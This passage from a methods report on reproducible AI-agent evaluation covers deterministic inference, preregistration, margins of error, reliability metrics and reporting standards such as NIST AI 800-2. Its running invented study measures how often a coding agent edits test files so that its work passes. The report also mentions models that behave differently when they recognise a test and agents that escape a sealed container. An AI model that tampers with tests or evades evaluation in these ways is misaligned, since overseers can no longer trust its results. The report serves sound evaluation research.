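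Other things vary on a server besides batch size. The software may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse work from an earlier request that began in the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a broader definition of determinism. They call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator always produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position in the output.

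Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons, as did SGLang's with one of the two attention kernels they tried. With Gemma 3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's failed all 90 that divided the prompt differently. vLLM's developers list Llama 3.1 among the models they have checked, but not Gemma 3. Qin and colleagues also built their own system, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that its scheduling, memory and selected kernels preserve the scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

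These failures show that turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical output, so a team needs to test the mode with its own model. The texts may still have been identical, because a difference in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

| What has to stay the same | Why it matters | Does a batch-invariant mode take care of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The number of requests in the batch | It can change the order of additions | Yes, for models on which the mode works |
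| How the server divides the prompt and reuses earlier work | This can also change the order | Only with some models and kernels |
| The number of GPUs that share the model | They combine their partial sums differently | Not in general |
| GPU type and software versions | Different kernels may add in a different order | No |
| Number format | It determines how much each step rounds | No |
| Seed, if the temperature is above zero | It determines the random numbers | No, the team has to set it |
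| Everything the model reads | One changed character can alter all the later scores | No |

Researchers are working to close some of these gaps. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, for example, addresses differences in output caused by changing the number of GPUs.

In a test of an agent, the requirement in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet, because the agent also reads the results of its own commands. In the invented study, the test program might report that the tests took 0.31 seconds in one run and 0.32 in the next. The prompt for the agent's next step would then differ, so even a deterministic server could return a different action. The team can remove such timings from the output before the agent sees it.

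### The dispute over deterministic inference

He considers this kind of variation a fault that engineers can and should fix. Identical output lets them reproduce a failure and check whether a repair works. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. He found that small numerical differences between the system that generates the answers and the one that trains on them could make training collapse. When the two systems matched exactly, training ran smoothly.

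Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, and write that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a single fixed answer hides most of what the model might do, and can make it look reliable when small changes to the prompt would make it fail. Determinism also prevents methods that improve reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking the most common result. In safety testing, rare but dangerous answers appear only when researchers draw many samples and vary the prompts. Determinism could also help an attacker, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards once would work every time.

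In the invented study, greedy decoding could hide rare tampering. If the agent has a 0.7 probability of opening the program file and 0.3 of opening the test file, greedy decoding always opens the program file, so any tampering that begins with opening the test file never occurs. Greedy decoding can also overstate the tampering rate. If it led to tampering on all ten affected tasks, a fully deterministic system would tamper in 50 of 500 runs, or 10% instead of 8%. The five runs of each task would be identical, so the extra four would add no information.

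This is a good argument against measuring a rate with greedy decoding, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant kernels. Joshi and colleagues treat the two as parts of one ideal, although they are separate choices. A team that uses batch-invariant kernels, a temperature of 0.7 and five different seeds gets five draws from the model's distribution and can reproduce each one. vLLM's example uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. This setup hides nothing about the distribution as long as the team uses enough seeds.

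The two sides also agree more about practice than their language suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some scientific audits. For most other purposes they prefer distributional reproducibility, meaning that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend several sampled runs with error bars when a team has the computing power, and the 32-bit format when it has only enough for one greedy run.

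The remaining question is mostly whether deterministic kernels are worth the extra computing time, which a team could use for more runs. More runs are usually better for estimating how often an agent tampers, since the individual texts don't need to match. But being able to replay a run is worth a considerable slowdown if the aim is to find out why the agent tampered in that run. Replaying also helps with experiments on a single run, such as removing one sentence from the instructions and seeing where the agent first acts differently. Without determinism, the agent might have acted differently even if the sentence had stayed in.

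The invented team can't remove the variation in its rented model, so it treats that variation as part of what it is measuring and relies on repeated runs. To make runs repeatable on the downloaded model that it uses as a control, it picks one from vLLM's list of checked models, turns on batch invariance and records the seed for each run. It keeps the temperature above zero and uses a different seed for each of the five runs of a task. If the model's computation took all ten and a half hours of the study, a slowdown like SGLang's would add about three and a half hours.

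A second team with the same type of GPU and the same software can then repeat the control runs with the original seeds and compare the transcripts token by token. If two transcripts diverge, the first place to look for the cause is the text just before that point, which may include a different error message or a timing that nobody removed. Once the transcripts match, the second team switches to new seeds to check that the result didn't depend on the original random draws.

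## Planning the runs and stating the uncertainty

An agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so a measured rate such as 8% needs a margin of error. The width of that margin depends on the numbers of tasks and runs, and on whether the claim covers only the tasks in the test or others like them. The team has to decide what to count before looking at the results, because no margin of error can correct for choices made afterwards.

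### What to decide before the first run

The invented team first defines tampering as any difference between the original test files and those present at the end of a run. This definition misses an agent that edits a test and later restores it, so a team interested in such edits would also have to search the transcripts. Each task's tampering rate is the share of its five runs that involve tampering, and the headline figure is the average rate across the hundred tasks.

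The next decision is which runs to leave out. Some produce nothing to score, for example because the provider's endpoint failed. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which measures how often agents break rules, excludes such runs from its rates and reports the number excluded beside each rate. The paper acknowledges that excluding them favours a model that refuses to start hard tasks.

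If 20 of the invented study's 460 runs without tampering had broken off early, excluding them would raise the tampering rate only from 8% to 8.3%. But the rate would have been 12% if the agent would have tampered in all 20 had they continued. The team decides to repeat a run once if the endpoint or the sandbox failed. It keeps every other run, including those that ran out of time or memory, because the agent's choices may have caused that.

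The team also needs separate tasks for trying out the instructions, the scaffold and the grader. Doing this on the hundred tasks in the study could bias the result. Suppose the team tried ten wordings of the instructions, all with the same true rate of 8%, and kept the one that produced the most tampering. By chance alone, that wording would show about 9% on average. The team therefore writes 30 extra tasks, does all its tuning on them and leaves them out of the final figure.

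*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a strict way to protect the final tasks. Before producing any output on a final test, the researchers recorded the system, the competing methods, the data, the scorer and the hypotheses in a file, along with digests that would reveal any later change. They then ran the test once.

### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers put their hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a time-stamped document before they collect or analyse the data, so that outsiders can check which decisions came before the results. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* distinguishes confirmatory analyses, which researchers plan in advance to test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for unexpected patterns. If the invented team noticed afterwards that most of the tampering involved long test files, it could suggest testing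 this in another study, but its own data would not confirm it.

Researchers sometimes present such a discovery as something they had predicted. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that they can do this unintentionally, for example through hindsight bias, and that the resulting claims are less likely to replicate.

Preregistration gives weaker protection when the language model being tested is already available, because a researcher can try many settings in private and then register one that gives the desired result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies.

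They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was what share of a set of peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which was presumably none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary was lower in calories, which was about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination gave a false result on one model, it did not give one on the next model about 73% of the time. In the part of the experiment they had preregistered, six of seven false results disappeared on the new model.

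Some of this apparent protection may be due to chance. In the diary task, a combination counted as giving a false result if the model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that level about 30% of the time, so many of these false results would probably have disappeared in any repetition.

The invented team wants to know about a model that already exists, so it can't wait for the next one. It can still register its plan before it runs the hundred tasks and disclose what it has already tried. The template from Thomas and colleagues is useful for this too. It covers the full prompts and settings, the formula for the measure, how invalid outputs are defined and handled, the number of test items and the dataset version.

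*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its pass criteria, prompts and scoring scripts in advance, because criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword. The researchers left the original file unedited even if they later found a mistake.

*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of what models omit from medical answers, lists each planned analysis beside the one the researchers ran. Their plan excluded empty answers, but their analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. Under the original plan, five of the six models met the criterion for harmful omission, but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as an omission is reasonable, but readers need to see both versions to judge the change.

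### Three margins for one result

The tampering rate has two sources of variation. The agent may behave differently in different runs of one task, and some tasks provoke more tampering than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation between tasks "data noise". Data noise doesn't matter if a claim is only about the tasks in the test.

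In the formulas below, *n* is the number of tasks, *K* the number of runs per task, *p*ᵢ the measured rate on task *i*, and *p* the average of these rates. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. A 95% margin extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If the team repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

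For a claim about these exact hundred tasks, only the variation between runs matters:

SE = √( Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*K* − 1) ) / *n*

The ninety tasks without tampering add nothing to the sum. Each of the other ten adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.04, for a total of 0.4. The square root of 0.4 is 0.632, and dividing by 100 gives a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. The margin is therefore about 1.2 points.

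A common shortcut treats all 500 runs as independent draws:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*nK*) ) = √( 0.08 × 0.92 / 500 )

This gives 1.21 points and a margin of 2.4, which overstates the uncertainty in a claim about these tasks but is too narrow for a claim about similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this kind of pooling because answers to the same question are not independent.

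For broader claims, Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection. The team first averages the runs of each task and then measures how much those averages differ:

SE = √( Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

Ten tasks are 0.72 above the overall average and ninety are 0.08 below it, so the squared differences add up to 5.76. Dividing by 100 × 99 and taking the square root gives 2.41 points. The margin is 4.7 points, so the interval runs from 3.3% to 12.7%. This formula needs no separate term for variation between runs, because the task averages already reflect it.

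"Tasks like these" means tasks the same team might have written in the same way. The 4.7 points do not cover the difference between such tasks and the repairs real users ask for.

The margin is also correct only if the tasks are independent. Miller shows that when questions are related, such as several about one passage of text, the correct standard error can be more than three times as large as the simple one. If the invented tasks came from 20 projects, with five tasks each, and the ten affected tasks were all in two of them, the margin would be about 11 points.

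### More runs or more tasks

Miller's analysis also shows how much extra runs help. The squared standard error for tasks like these is

SE² = (*B* + *W* / *K*) / *n*

Here *B* is the variance between the tasks' true rates, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. In the invented study, *B* is about 0.054 and *W* is 0.020. Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

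| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.72 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.41 | 4.7 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.33 | 4.6 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 1.60 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.21 | 2.4 |

Repeating the same hundred tasks, however many times, would reduce the standard error only from 2.41 to 2.33 points. Using four times as many tasks would halve it. Spreading the same 500 runs over 500 tasks would reduce it almost as much, but the team would have to write 400 more tasks. With one run per task, the team also couldn't tell whether a few tasks provoke nearly all the tampering.

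Repeated runs are more useful when results on the same task vary more. In one of Miller's examples, a model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, and answering it four times halves it. Unlimited answers would reduce it by two thirds, compared with 27% in the invented study.

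The team can roughly estimate *B* and *W* from its 30 tuning tasks and use them to choose the size of the study. For a margin of *m*, it needs about 3.84 × (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *m*² tasks. With the values above and five runs per task, it would need about 250 tasks for a margin of 3 points.

Lowering the temperature can distort the measured rate, and Miller points out that it may not make the score more precise. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread success rates across questions, temperature zero turns every rate into 0 or 100%. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

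The wording of the instructions is another source of uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that allow for prompt wording and the choice of grading model. More data makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around a figure that still depends on one prompt and one grader. The invented team's main grader compares files, so the choice of grading model doesn't affect its result, but the 8% still applies to only one wording of the instructions.

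If the team tried several wordings of a task, it would have to keep all of that task's results together in the analysis. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by redrawing whole questions at random rather than individual paraphrases.

### Comparing two agents or two conditions

Bjarnason and colleagues used the variation in their 60,000 runs to calculate how often a team has to repeat a test to detect a difference between two agents. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a team needs 9 passes through all 500 tasks with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical 2-point improvement. It needs 36 passes for a 1-point improvement and 2 for a 5-point improvement. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to claims about those 500 tasks.

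If both agents attempt the same tasks, the team can calculate the difference in score on each task and average the differences. This cancels out the effect of a task being easy or hard for both agents. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers each problem once and only their average scores are compared, the scores have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

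Extra runs thus help much more in a comparison than in estimating one rate. If the invented team ran each task five times in each version of its sandbox, realistic and placeholder, and the version had no effect, the margin on the difference would be about 1.8 points with a task-by-task comparison and 6.7 points without one.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, is about the distinction behind the 1.2-point and 4.7-point margins. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

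Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have almost the same value but very different margins of error. According to NIST's *New Report*, a simple calculation based on the spread of the question scores gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so any claim that one model beats another has to specify the measure.

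Keller and colleagues also recommend the generalized linear mixed model, which few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates their spread. When its assumptions fit the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy are similar to those from simple averaging but have narrower intervals.

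The method also estimates each question's difficulty, which can reveal faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

It can also separate the variation between questions from the variation between attempts at one question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. These averages don't show that the models were more consistent on each question in the table task but differed more from question to question.

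A mixed model gives more precise estimates by making more assumptions. The invented study would probably violate the standard assumption that tasks are drawn from a single bell curve, because its tasks form two separate groups. The method offers some ways to check such assumptions. The simpler formula is safer for one agent and a hundred tasks, and mixed models make more sense when a team has results from many language models on the same questions.

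### Where the usual margins fail

All the margins so far rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model fails all 20 questions in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. If it answers one correctly, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a success rate can't be negative.

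Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend two replacements that are just as easy to compute. The first is the Wilson interval, which for *N* independent results with an average of *p* and *z* = 1.96 is

( *p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

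For one success in 20 it gives 0.9% to 23.6%, and for none it gives 0 to 16%.

The second is a Bayesian interval. It first treats every possible rate as equally likely, then updates this with the results and gives the range that holds the middle 95% of the updated probability. For questions in related groups, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups was accurate at every size they tried.

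The main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution those methods assumed. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues don't object to the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions, so their disagreement with Miller is mainly about small tests.

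This matters in the invented study because it has only 100 tasks. The Wilson interval for the share of tasks that provoke tampering, 10 out of 100, runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. If the agent tampers in 80% of runs on such tasks, the overall rate is between 4.4% and 14%. This correction is rough because the 80% is also an estimate, but the original interval of 3.3% to 12.7% appears too low at both ends.

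### Rare behaviour

A team that sees no tampering at all can still calculate how common it might be. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *N* runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing none is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

With 500 runs this gives 0.6%, and 3/*N* is a good approximation. But if the five runs of a task always agree, the team has only 100 independent results and the limit is about 3%. In practice the limit is usually between these figures, and it would be close to 3% for an agent as consistent on each task as the one in the invented study.

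The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a rare behaviour. It takes 299 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05.

The choice of tasks again matters more than the number of runs. If one task in a hundred provokes tampering, and does so in 80% of its runs, the overall rate is 0.8%. A study with 100 tasks and five runs each has only a 63% chance of recording any tampering, because it may not include such a task. Spreading the same 500 runs over 500 tasks raises the chance to 98%.

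Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. In a test with 520 harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence.

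Kaur concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the rates are high enough. If two theories put the rate of harmful answers at 1% and 0.5%, even one harmful answer in 520 supports the safer theory, because about five would be expected at 1%. A clean result supports the same theory more strongly.

For very rare harms, Kaur argues that a better search is more useful than a larger test. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A fixed set of requests would need about 4,400 prompts for equally strong evidence if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and real teams seldom know their own rates. Kaur also warns that the calculations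 may not hold for a model that recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

### Success in any run and success in every run

Whether an average success rate of 80% on a task is good enough depends on how the agent will be used. If a person can check several attempts and keep the best, one success may be enough, but an agent that acts without supervision has to succeed every time. Researchers therefore also report pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs succeed.

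For a task with *c* successes in *m* runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. They then average over all the tasks. With one of their more consistent agents, based on Devstral-2, the success rate was 63.5% for a single run, 76.2% for any of five and 49.1% for all five.

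For a harmful behaviour, the worrying figure is the chance that it happens at least once. In the invented study, each of the ten affected tasks was run five times. Any two of those five runs include at least one with tampering, and in 6 of the 10 possible pairs both runs do. Averaged over all hundred tasks, the chance that the agent tampers at least once in two runs is 10%, and the chance that it tampers in both is 6%.

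These estimates are crude when *k* equals the number of runs. No task had tampering in all five runs, so the estimate for all five is zero. But if the true rate on the ten tasks is 80%, each of them has about a one-in-three chance of tampering in all five runs, which averages to 3.3% over all the tasks. A team that wants to estimate the chance of five successes in a row therefore needs more than five runs per task.

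### Measuring an agent's reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same. Robustness covers how well the agent copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

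Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2*p*ᵢ − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. In the invented study, with tampering as the outcome, the ninety tasks without tampering score 1 and the other ten score 0.36, for an average of 0.94. With only five runs per task, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, because even an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average.

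Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved far less than accuracy over that period, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

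Most models handled technical faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of their instructions. Newer models' confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, it did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones noticeably better than older models' confidence did.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. The consistency formula may also explain part of the result, because it gives a perfect score to a task on which every run fails.

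Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe, but a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The gap between accuracy and reliability is therefore better established for these two benchmarks than for agents in general.

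In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), members of the same group ask NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement in its guide to automated tests. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Their main argument is that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find and fix the cause or keep it away from those tasks, but they can do neither if it fails on different tasks each time. The case for repeated runs is strong when the aim is to learn how an agent fails, but a team that only wants to estimate an average across many similar tasks may do better to spend the money on more tasks.

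## What to record and report

A published rate and its margin are of little use to a second team that can't tell how the first team obtained them. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for publishing the records of agents' runs, gives an example. The open-weight model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The weights were identical, but the programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently, which caused the 14.9-point gap. A third party couldn't rescore the answers under the other program's rules because nobody had published the necessary prompts and outputs.

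*Rollout Cards* attributes such disputes to teams scoring each run once and discarding the record, and to teams following different reporting rules without disclosing them. Discarding records does more lasting damage, because a team that has kept its records can still correct a poor report.

### Missing records

*Scientific Agents* (2026), a test of whether profession-specific system prompts help a model with scientific tasks, gives an unusually open account of what the researchers did not record or publish. They published the prompts, but not the evaluation program, the grading scripts, the raw outputs or the transcripts. They recorded the gateway, OpenRouter, and the model, `google/gemini-3.8-flash`, but no fixed snapshot. The evaluation program set no temperature, top-p or seed, and the researchers kept neither the requests nor the values the provider used. They fixed the version of the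 agent software but did not archive the container. When they recovered 27 more transcripts from cloud storage, only 19 matched the recorded final text, token totals and number of turns.

The paper concludes that readers can't regenerate or audit its estimates from the public material alone. That is a serious limitation, but reporting it helps readers because they don't have to guess whether they can check the estimates.

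*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that combine a language model with other steps, such as searching documents or using tools. It found that 75% of the papers lacked randomness controls and 61% lacked intermediate traces, which record what happened between input and final answer. Outsiders therefore can't fully check many of the results, but the results may still be correct, since the audit measured only which materials were available.

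### The EU code and official guidance

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the only one of the main documents on reporting that is directly tied to law. It offers companies that provide general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other means, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

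Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if the researchers have correctly identified its cause, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. In the invented study, a memory limit that caused tampering would weaken internal validity, and an agent that behaved better because it recognised the test would weaken external validity.

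These three terms don't specify how many runs a provider should make or which files to keep. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects suggested practices that may promote all three, arranged by stage from design to documentation.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the appendix also says that providers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A provider is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may use this access to run their own tests, so an external assessment does not necessarily repeat the provider's.

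The US guide, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It is probably still a draft, since NIST had announced no final version by early December. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to limit their claims to a test's intended scope. NIST also suggests that they consider reporting results for each test item alongside the totals.

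The draft is more cautious about releasing transcripts, which it calls an "emerging practice". Princeton University's comment on the draft argues that evaluating an agent's safety is impossible without transcripts. When the Princeton researchers had a language model check transcripts from the customer-service test τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores could not have revealed.

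The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether models steer home buyers by race, and found that its evaluation would break if the provider withdrew the model that graded the answers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights groups, recommends that evaluators document in advance how they would replace a grading model. NFHA staff also read the raw data and found faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

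The most detailed official list of things to record comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July, is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests. They should record:

- the model version, the provider and any known details of how the provider serves the model
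- the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompt templates, scoring rules, sampling settings and reasoning effort, including settings that they tried and discarded
- whether the model's safeguards were on
- full logs of both the tested model and any grading model, with a label that separates debugging runs from final ones.

The Network tells evaluators to retain these logs, which is a weaker demand than publishing them.

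The Network's guidance excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, and the invented study is both. The Network says many of its practices still apply to agents, but it leaves scaffold design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability to other documents. It names the NIST draft, an example protocol from METR, a paper by Rabanser and colleagues, and the paper *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. None of these is a finished official standard, so a team that tests agents has to assemble its own.

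### METR's protocol and incident reports

METR (2024) offered version 0.1 of its protocol as an example. The protocol measures whether a model is capable enough to cause serious harm on its own. METR designed it for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

The protocol sets a stricter rule for the number of runs than the other documents do. Suppose a developer's safety case requires 95% confidence that its model scores below a threshold, but the confidence interval after one run of each task includes the threshold. The developer must either keep rerunning the full set of tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as scoring above it. Checking after every round makes it more likely that the interval will at some point fall below the threshold by chance, so the calculation has to correct for the repeated checks.

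METR also wants a person to read the transcript of every run that scored below full marks, to find out whether the task, grader, infrastructure or scaffold was at fault. In a study of conduct, the transcripts of successful runs need to be read too, because tampering can make a run look successful.

Testers should write a separate report when an agent exceeds its permitted scope. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. It advises them to collect and retain evidence after an incident, notify the government and share information publicly. It defines an incident as significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Reaching the internet from a sealed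 container would count as an incident, but editing a test file inside it probably would not.

### Proposals from researchers

Pattnayak and Bhatia turned their audit into a short checklist for authors and reviewers. It covers the prompts, the configuration of any grading model, saved copies of the documents a system searched, and the intermediate traces. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a package for agents that includes commit hashes for the environment and tasks, logs detailed enough to replay a run, confidence intervals, a classification of failures and a statement of the conditions tested. Tools already exist for the hashes, logs and intervals, but not for classifying failures automatically or mapping the conditions.

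*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that the conference require a "drift-audit artifact" from any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted model, because these models can change after publication. The artifact would contain a few inexpensive probes, a machine-readable record of how the authors obtained the results, and a script that anyone can rerun later. A probe might check that the model still follows a required format, calls the right tool, or refuses a certain request.

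Such probes could all pass while the tampering rate fell from 8% to 3%. The invented team could make a better probe by running each of its ten affected tasks once. If the agent still tampers in 80% of runs on these tasks, the chance of seeing tampering in five or fewer of the ten runs is about 3%. If its rate has dropped to 30%, that chance is about 95%. Ten runs would reveal a large change in this behaviour, but not a new tendency to tamper on the other ninety tasks.

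Conferences already use checklists, though some of the wording predates these concerns. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reprints guidance that lists several acceptable ways to make results reproducible, including releasing code and data, giving detailed instructions and providing "access to a hosted model". Hosted access is a weak guarantee when a provider can withdraw the model within months.

Specialist fields have checklists too. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, goes through the medical guideline TRIPOD-LLM row by row. It explains why any row doesn't apply, and notes that its abstract leaves out the model names and versions. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) uses a software-engineering checklist and rates its own record of versions and settings as "partial". It had only one to three sessions per programming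 language and did not release the raw transcripts, which Claude Code stores on the user's machine.

Authors fill in these checklists themselves, so a completed row shows that they considered the item, but not that another team could work from what they provide. The ACM's badges involve people other than the authors, with separate badges for papers whose artifacts are in a public archive, whose artifacts reviewers have examined, and whose main results another team has obtained. Measuring how well badges predict later reproduction requires repeated tests.

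### The demands compared

In the table, "general" means a broad demand, such as reproducibility or sharing the details of a test, would cover the item. A dash means the item is not among the document's main demands.

| Document and status | Model version | Serving provider | Sampling settings | Environment | Number of runs | Uncertainty | Transcripts | Rerun by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
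| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, voluntary) | General | General | Document | General | Weigh precision against cost | Report | Release is an emerging practice | — |
| Network best practice (official guidance) | Record | Record | Record and justify | Left to other documents | Several per item | Report | Retain in full | — |
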